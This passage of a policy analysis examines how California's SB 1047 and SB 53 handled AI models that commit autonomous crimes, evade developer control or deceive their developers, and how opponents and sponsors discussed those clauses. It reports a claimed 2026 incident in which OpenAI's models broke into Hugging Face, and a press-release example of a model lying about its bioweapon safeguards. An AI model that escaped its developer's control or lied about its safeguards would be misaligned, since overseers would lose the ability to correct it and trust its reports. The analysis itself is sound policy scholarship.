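Chamber of Progress objected to the requirement to certify a model's safety, but its ridicule was plainly aimed at loss of control. In a passage quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, it accused the bill of forcing developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok", with "no basis in reality". Other critics also objected to the bill's foundations. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) saw problems with its "underlying construct" even after the August amendments.

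Committee staff replied that leading researchers and the heads of AI companies had publicly said the opposite. They quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who supported the bill and called the risks "very real". This showed that respected experts shared the fear, but it was an appeal to authority and gave no example of a model out of control. Staff had little else to cite in April 2024. Since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, it is no longer tenable to say that models getting out of their developer's control has "no basis in reality", although the catastrophes in the bills remain hypothetical.

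### Anthropic's position on each bill

Anthropic criticised SB 1047, but in July 2024 it wrote that it took seriously both large-scale misuse and the potential for AI systems to "act autonomously in destructive ways". It thought most systems could not yet cause such harm but probably would be able to soon, and that companies had too little incentive to prevent it.

Anthropic's main objection was that the state could sue a developer over the quality of its safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's own plan was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities. The company feared that legislators or officials would write the wrong methods into law. It proposed that, unless a catastrophe was imminent, the state should check only that developers published and implemented a plan and were honest about it. If a catastrophe then happened, a poor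 plan would count against the developer in court.

Anthropic defended this liability by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. A court would not blame a manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on its laptop, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented the attack. But AI developers can train models to avoid destructive behaviour, so Anthropic argued that they have a duty to try. The argument is at least as strong when a model acts by itself, since there may be nobody else to hold responsible.

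The company left the autonomous-crime clause and its $500 million threshold alone. But some of its other proposals would have weakened the bill's protection against models acting on their own:

- **The catch-all:** Anthropic wanted to remove the entry on other grave harms as too vague. Harm by a model that fell outside the listed crimes might then have fallen outside the bill.
- **Computing clusters:** it wanted to delete the whole section on cloud customers, because federal rules already covered customer checks. The same section required cluster operators to be able to shut down a customer's models.
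- **Deletion:** it wanted courts to order "full securing", under which a developer would keep a few heavily guarded copies of a dangerous model's weights, in place of complete deletion.

Legislators kept the catch-all and the section on clusters. They removed the proposed regulator, as Anthropic had asked, and narrowed the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. On 21 August, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic said it was not certain of this, and it did not ask him to sign. It still worried that auditors might interpret the law too strictly and that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred.

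In this second letter, Anthropic based its case for regulation almost entirely on misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biology, and did not repeat the July warning about autonomous systems. It had not withdrawn that warning, and may have just chosen the argument most likely to persuade the governor.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, contrasting the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 the year before. It told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 53 would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors already did. It also argued that, without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their voluntary safety work.

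SB 53 has much in common with what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but it lacks the proposal's added liability after a catastrophe. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that, with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own safety plan, but it does little about a weak plan.

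### The attack on SB 53's definitions

In July 2025, after Wiener had turned SB 53 into a disclosure bill, opponents looked much more closely at its wording. The coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that existing software could commit a crime with "limited human intervention." It wanted the bill to cover only risks unique to advanced AI.

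The existence of ordinary malware was a weak reason to leave out capable agents. The coalition had a point, since a computer worm can spread and lock people's files with nobody directing it. But a worm follows fixed instructions, while a capable agent can choose its own targets and change its methods when one fails. The clause also applied only to disasters above the bill's thresholds.

Most of the coalition's objections to the definitions match later changes:

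| Objection in July 2025 | Enacted law | Did legislators make the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing software can commit crimes with "limited human intervention" | There must be "no meaningful" human oversight, intervention or supervision | Largely |
| Existing software can assist in a cyberattack | The model must conduct the attack, without meaningful oversight | Largely |
| Counting a "scheme, or course of conduct" makes the bill too broad | Only a single incident counts | Yes |
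| The bill should leave out public information, minor contributions and federal operations | It excludes all three, with conditions | Yes |
| Three overlapping terms describe similar risks | "Dangerous capability" is now part of "catastrophic risk" | Partly |
| The bill should leave out blackmail and theft by deception | It covers extortion and theft, including by false pretence | No |
| Developers cannot report incidents in models that others control | It has no general exemption for models that others have modified | No |

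The changes match the coalition's objections too closely to be mostly coincidence, and committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns. This does not prove that the coalition caused the changes. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*) that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, and that office may have had its own reasons.

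The changes to reportable incidents matched the requests in the coalition's letter less closely. The coalition wanted relief for developers whose models other companies had modified, and clearer triggers for a report. Legislators instead excluded most events in which nobody was hurt, but a developer could still have to report an injury caused by a model it no longer controlled. Exempting such models might have met the coalition's objection while weakening safety less, because developers would still have had to report escapes from their own computers.

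Chamber of Progress was the only opponent in the table to single out evasion of human control, which it called a "highly abstract" risk. It feared that, without technical criteria, officials might investigate companies over what a model could do rather than what it had done. The group was right that the bill didn't define evasion, but the provision it cited only required developers to describe their own tests, so they could choose the criteria. Part of the group's letter also seems to be about an older version of the bill, since the group objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was no longer in the July text.

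The enacted version of the passage that Chamber of Progress cited covers thresholds for catastrophic risk in general and no longer mentions evasion. The change made little legal difference, because the definition of catastrophic risk still includes evasion.

By September, the coalition was objecting to other provisions. In the parts of its letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, the Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet thanked legislators for improving the bill and did not mention autonomous crime or evasion. They objected to a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also called it unnecessary to send the state quarterly summaries of internal risks, and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them, but did not dispute that a model might circumvent oversight inside a company.

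### Four explanations

**The clauses may have placed little burden on companies.** If so, opponents should have concentrated on the provisions that meant work or legal risk, and the companies that a provision would burden most should have objected most strongly. The opposition to SB 1047 fits this well. Opponents repeatedly attacked liability, audits and customer checks, while the autonomous-crime clause mainly added another kind of harm to tests that developers would have had to run anyway. The shutdown requirement is an even better test. It was a real worry for people who publish a model's weights, and Andreessen Horowitz, a leading investor in open-source AI, attacked it at length. Anthropic, which runs its models on servers it can control, did not object to having an off switch.

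The explanation fits July 2025 less well. SB 53 would have required developers mainly to publish plans and report incidents, yet the coalition went through its definitions almost word by word. Companies may have expected a definition in a disclosure law to reappear in a stricter one. That reason appears in none of the letters, so it is only a guess.

The record counts against the explanation, at least for SB 53, that the autonomous-crime clause seemed unremarkable because it read like ordinary criminal law. Familiarity with crimes such as theft and extortion would explain why Andreessen Horowitz passed over the clause in 2024. If the explanation were right, opponents should also have found the autonomous-crime clause easier to accept than the one on evasion of control, which has no equivalent in criminal law. But in 2025 the coalition attacked the autonomous-crime clause because the conduct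 was familiar from existing software, and it left the evasion clause alone.

In April 2024, Chamber of Progress attacked the premise of the clauses instead of their wording. It treated rogue models as science fiction, so it had little reason to propose better language about them. Few other opponents took this approach. The Chamber of Commerce coalition and Andreessen Horowitz wrote detailed legal criticism with section numbers, and Chamber of Progress also cited a section number when it attacked the evasion clause the next year. Some later critics stayed general. A column in Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* asked how far legislators could go before the state's largest source of tax revenue began to leave.

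**SB 53 asked only for disclosure of what companies already did.** If that shaped the response, companies with published safety plans should have supported the bill, and the rest should have complained about secrecy and paperwork. Anthropic gave this reason for its endorsement, and the September letter contains many such complaints. OpenAI fits this pattern less well. It had also published a safety framework, but CalMatters reports that it opposed SB 53 and argued for a national policy. SB 53's focus on disclosure also can't explain why opponents said so little about autonomous crime in 2024, when they were fighting SB 1047. The timing is a problem as well, because the coalition made its sharpest attack on the definitions after SB 53 had become a disclosure bill.

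Low cost is the best of the four explanations for 2024. For September 2025, a simpler explanation is that the coalition had already got most of what it wanted on the definitions and had turned to other issues.

Legislators rewrote the text around the evasion clause but left its test unchanged. The test may have survived because the coalition had asked for a bill about risks unique to advanced AI. A model evading its developer's control is a clearer example of such a risk than theft or a cyberattack, so the coalition would have found it awkward to object to the clause.

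## Whether the sponsors played the clauses down

Opponents might also have said little about these clauses because the bills' backers gave them little publicity. The sponsors may have hidden the clauses, chosen to stress other risks, or simply left the clauses out of short summaries, and each possibility needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The sponsors hid the clauses | False descriptions of the bill, denials that it covered models acting alone, or private instructions not to mention them |
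| The sponsors chose to stress other risks | A statement that they did so on purpose, or a pattern of naming loss of control only to sympathetic audiences |
| Short summaries left the clauses out | Gaps in brief texts but not in long ones, and similar gaps in descriptions by people with no stake in the bill |

The California legislature publishes every version of a bill, so anyone could read SB 1047's autonomous-crime clause from the day Wiener introduced it. The business groups that opposed the bill cited section numbers in their letters, so a lack of publicity can hardly explain why they passed over the clause. Publicity matters more for voters, journalists and busy legislators, who often rely on summaries.

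### What the SB 1047 campaign published

The campaign's web page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* listed the extreme risks the bill covered near the top: cyberattacks, "Autonomous crime causing $500M in damage", and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer further down mentioned "autonomously executed criminal activity". But another answer said the bill's hazards ran "from cyberattacks to the development of biological weapons".

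That last phrase gives two examples on a page that mentions autonomous crime twice, though when quoted alone it looks like an attempt to present SB 1047 as a bill about misuse. The page also seems to combine text from different stages of the campaign, since one answer gives the bill a broader scope than the list at the top does.

The page does emphasize misuse in other ways. It describes the required safeguards as preventing "the misuse of dangerous capabilities", and it never explains what autonomous crime is, so a reader could easily picture a criminal using an automated tool. It mentions that developers must be able to shut models down but doesn't explain why anyone might need to. It omits the rules on escaped weights and on models that build other models.

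The longer *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives autonomous crime its own entry and explains full shutdown. It says only that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and does not define an incident. A reader would not learn that incidents could include a model acting unprompted or the escape of its weights. But the omitted definition also covered unauthorised use of a model, which is misuse, so the omission is weak evidence that the writer wanted to hide loss of control.

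The same guide makes the autonomous-crime clause sound narrower than it was. By the time of the guide, around 19 August 2024, the clause probably already covered models acting with "limited human oversight", but the guide still uses the word "autonomously". It also leaves out mass casualties and gives only the $500 million threshold, but it does the same in its entry on cyberattacks, which suggests that the writer was just saving space.

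Calvin's overview of the August amendments does not mention any change to the clause, probably because Wiener had already rewritten it in the 3 July amendment. If the rewrite came in August, the omission would be awkward, because the new wording brought ordinary theft and fraud back into the bill and the overview was meant to reassure industry. Calvin did disclose the removal of full shutdown and deletion from the remedies the bill named, which people worried about loss of control might have disliked.

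Calvin had another chance to mention the rewrite in August, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast debate *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. The host asked what had changed since they last spoke in the spring, a period that includes July. Calvin discussed the regulator, perjury, cloud pricing and the standard of care, all of which people had argued about publicly. He didn't mention the autonomous-crime clause, but few people had argued about it, so leaving it out of a spoken list seems natural.

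Lack of space is only a partial excuse for the omissions in the campaign's material, because a few words are enough to mention autonomous harm. The Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047 but did not sponsor it, published a short summary, *SB 1047: What You Need to Know*, that includes harm from a model's "own autonomous actions" in its definition of critical harm.

People outside the campaign left the clause out too. Fortune (2024) introduced SB 1047 as a bill against the use of AI for "nefarious purposes" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The magazine had no obvious reason to protect the sponsors, although its reporter might have taken the description from them.

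Members of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection received a much blunter description from their staff. The staff's June 2024 analysis opened with the warning about loss of control and human extinction. Staff quoted the warning again on the next page, where they called the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of that danger. They also wrote of "rogue models" and reprinted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, along with part of an open letter that asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

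The analysis is not evidence that the sponsors promoted the subject, because staff wrote it. But given the analysis, it is very unlikely that anyone could have hidden the subject from the committee. In his own statement in the same document, Wiener names no particular danger, whether from rogue models or from weapons.

### What the people behind SB 1047 said

Calvin gave the plainest account of the bill's purpose in an interview on 19 August 2024 with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers in fields such as AI safety. Asked at the start which risks SB 1047 addressed, he named weapons of mass destruction, severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems "autonomously causing different types of havoc and evading human control". He took these categories from President Biden's executive order and said the bill tried to continue from where the order had stopped.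 This supports the theory that the drafters worked from the order.

Someone trying to hide the clauses would not have said this in public. If anything, Calvin overstated what SB 1047 covered, because a model that evaded control without causing enormous damage would not have caused a critical harm. But his audience was probably sympathetic, and the episode came out after the Assembly had passed the bill, so it could not have informed that vote.

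Wiener had sounded quite different two weeks earlier in Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), where he listed the bill's critical harms as weapons, cybercrime, damage to critical infrastructure, and harms on a similar scale. He left out autonomous crime, but he was answering a question about national security and may have been summarising quickly.

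At the end of the interview, Kevin Frazier, a law professor, asked for Wiener's "p(doom)", slang for the estimated chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster. Wiener replied, "I'm not a doomer." He set aside the idea of robots taking over and said he was focused on harms such as a power grid shutdown, which people could easily picture and criminals already attempt.

Wiener contrasted a danger that people "can get their heads around" with one that sounds like a film, which is the best evidence that anybody chose to stress other risks. But Wiener was the bill's author and may not have been speaking for its sponsors. He may also have meant what he said, since a legislator can worry more about the power grid than about rogue AI and still want a bill that covers both. Earlier in the interview, he had talked about designing a model to reduce the risk "that the model will shut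 down the grid", so he did not treat the grid purely as a matter of misuse.

Dan Hendrycks, a founder of the Center for AI Safety, used more neutral language. PetaPixel's *Controversial California Senate Bill Aims to Curtail AI's Greatest Dangers* (2024) repeats his comment to the New York Times that the bill called for making sure AI systems had no hazards or, if they did, had appropriate safeguards. By hazards he could have meant misuse, loss of control or both. In an undated profile, AI2050's *Community Perspective*, he described his focus as estimating whether AI could make a bioweapon or carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

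However, Hendrycks had spoken publicly about models acting on their own. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from when Elon Musk's company xAI was new, he spent at least 18 minutes on rogue AI, how to give models the right values, and how their goals might drift, before moving on to models that seek power.

After the veto, the bill's supporters had less reason to choose their words carefully. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post that draws on anonymous supporters, describes SB 1047 as a way to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes". Yet the blogger's example of what motivated the bill is bioterrorism. He explains that people in his movement focused on runaway superintelligence around 2010 because no other risk was large enough to foresee that early, and that they later came to worry about AI-assisted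 bioterrorism and wars too. If he is right, much of the talk about weapons was sincere.

The sponsors also had different aims. According to the same post, Economic Security California Action came up with CalCompute, the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, and someone made a deal to combine both sets of proposals in one bill. Most of the direct testimony about the campaign comes from Wiener, Calvin and people close to the Center for AI Safety. It includes little about how Economic Security California Action or Encode Justice thought the bill should be presented.

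### The charge of a hidden agenda

Some critics accused the sponsors of lying about what SB 1047 was for. The writer Daniel Jeffries made this case in particular detail on X in May 2024. After listening to Hendrycks for several hours, Jeffries called him charming, intelligent and "incredibly dangerous", because he thought Hendrycks was good at masking his intentions. Jeffries claimed that Hendrycks put the chance of AI killing everyone at 80 percent. He concluded that the bill's real aims were to confine advanced AI to a few tightly controlled companies, destroy open-source AI, and hold developers responsible forever for any misuse of their models.

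*The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a post on the blog From the New World, described the bill as serving billionaires who believed in human extinction and paid the salaries of the Center for AI Safety. It also accused Wiener of holding back basic improvements until August so that he could control the story.

The charge is more persuasive when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. The Center for AI Safety had publicly warned of extinction from AI, and its advocacy arm then sponsored a bill that Wiener explained to the public by talking about criminals and the power grid. Voters might reasonably have wanted to know how much fear of rogue AI motivated the bill, because that could indicate what its backers would ask for next. Calvin himself told 80,000 Hours that many opponents objected less to the bill's details than to what they saw as a first step towards shutting down AI development.

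The early text also gave critics some basis for their objections. A reader could take the February definition of a full shutdown to include copies of a model on strangers' computers. Jeffries quoted a passage under which a model's capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

Neither Jeffries nor From the New World accused the sponsors of hiding the clauses on autonomous crime or escape. They thought the sponsors' fear of extinction was obvious, and objected that people with that fear were writing laws for everyone else. Critics could call the sponsors "doomers" only because the sponsors' side had discussed extinction publicly.

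The evidence for the alleged plot is weak as well. Accepting amendments that exempted downloaded copies from the shutdown rule would have made little sense if the aim had been to destroy open-source AI. Jeffries reported that Hendrycks thought a sudden leap to superintelligence unlikely and attributed belief in rogue AI to "cultural history". Jeffries took the latter as a dig at people who had read too much science fiction. He treated Hendrycks's measured manner as a disguise, and on that reasoning nothing Hendrycks said could have counted in his favour.

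The blog From the New World made one specific complaint about the sponsors' publicity. A heading in Calvin's overview announced the "elimination" of the Frontier Model Division, the bill's proposed regulator, and the blog replied that legislators had merely renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. This is wrong, because the June version of the bill already had both bodies, with the division under the board. The heading still made the change sound bigger than it was, since an existing state agency took over what Calvin considered the division's three most important jobs, but Calvin disclosed this directly below the heading.

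In The Cognitive Revolution's debate, Dean Ball, a prominent critic of the bill, gave much the same account as Calvin. He said the division was gone, with some of its powers dropped and others moved elsewhere. He mainly objected that California was the wrong government to regulate AI and that there was too little evidence that extremely powerful AI would arrive soon.

A year after the veto, in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (2025), Frazier brought up accusations of "cloak and dagger" sessions, and Wiener blamed "conspiracy-brain", especially on X. He said he had published an outline of the bill in 2023 and texted the link to venture capitalists and senior people in tech, including some he expected to dislike it, but got very little feedback. He said he had also sent a draft to several people who later opposed the bill, and that some of them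 had thought it looked reasonable. By his account, SB 1047 drew little discussion for about three months after he introduced it, until a few large accounts on X attacked it.

*Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary*, a filmmaker's account of the campaign, gives a similar timeline. It dates the outline to September 2023 and says most people started paying attention between May and September 2024. The story about the draft is harder to check, because Wiener would not name the people he had sent it to.

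His answer is a good reply to the claim that he wrote the bill in secret, but it doesn't address whether he or the sponsors later chose to talk about some parts of it more than others. Astral Codex Ten comes closer, saying that supporters won respect without "adopting any rhetoric we considered dishonest". This is weak evidence, since supporters were judging their own conduct. The claim could also be true even if they chose their emphasis deliberately, because a campaigner can talk mostly about bioweapons for tactical reasons without saying anything false.

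The record therefore does not support the claim that SB 1047's sponsors hid the clauses. They named autonomous crime on their website and in their guide, and Calvin named evasion of control when an interviewer asked what the bill was for. Ordinary shortening explains most of the gaps in their material. There is some evidence that Wiener preferred to talk about more familiar dangers, but none that the sponsors agreed to keep quiet about loss of control. Internal emails or advice on messaging could change that conclusion.

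### SB 53's publicity

Senator Scott Wiener and the sponsors of SB 53 publicized its clauses on loss of control. The sponsors named the risk in their letter to legislators. In September 2025, Wiener's office published *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a press release that gives "loss of model control" as an example of an incident developers would have to report. It also calls the deception clause a "world-first requirement" and devotes a paragraph to explaining it.

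In that paragraph, a developer has built controls to stop its model from helping people make a bioweapon, and during routine testing the developer catches the model lying about how well those controls work. The example ties an unfamiliar worry about deceptive models to a familiar one about weapons. It also makes the clause sound slightly narrower than it is. As the press release describes it, the lie itself must increase the risk of catastrophe, whereas the law requires only that the deception demonstrate that the risk has increased.

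On loss of control, the release errs in the other direction. It omits that SB 53 requires a report under that heading only if somebody dies or suffers a bodily injury. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a September 2025 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, also omits this condition, and gives "loss of control of an agent" as an example of an incident that governments need to hear about before it becomes a catastrophe. Its readers would probably have expected the state to learn of a dangerous escape before anybody was hurt, which the law usually does not require.

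The newsletter's summary of catastrophic risk also lists the evasion clause alongside weapons and autonomous crime. The Center's advocacy arm was no longer a sponsor by then, but the summary shows that a short description of SB 53 could easily include the clause.

Not all of the publicity focused on loss of control. None of the eight supporters quoted in the press release mentions it, though none mentions bioweapons or cyberattacks either. According to CalMatters' transcript of an Assembly hearing on the bill, Wiener began with the veto of SB 1047 and the Working Group that followed. In the October interview with Frazier, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Wiener's example of a catastrophe was a chemical weapon event caused by a language model.

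The Working Group probably made loss of control easier to talk about. In 2024, Wiener would have had to defend the idea while critics dismissed the bill's supporters as doomers. A year later, his office could quote experts the governor had chosen. Wiener has not given this as his reason, and the experiments published in the meantime may have mattered as much.

The sponsors therefore did not play down the clauses in SB 53. A better criticism is that Wiener's office overstated the reporting duty. Anyone who relied on the press release would have expected the law to cover the Hugging Face breach.
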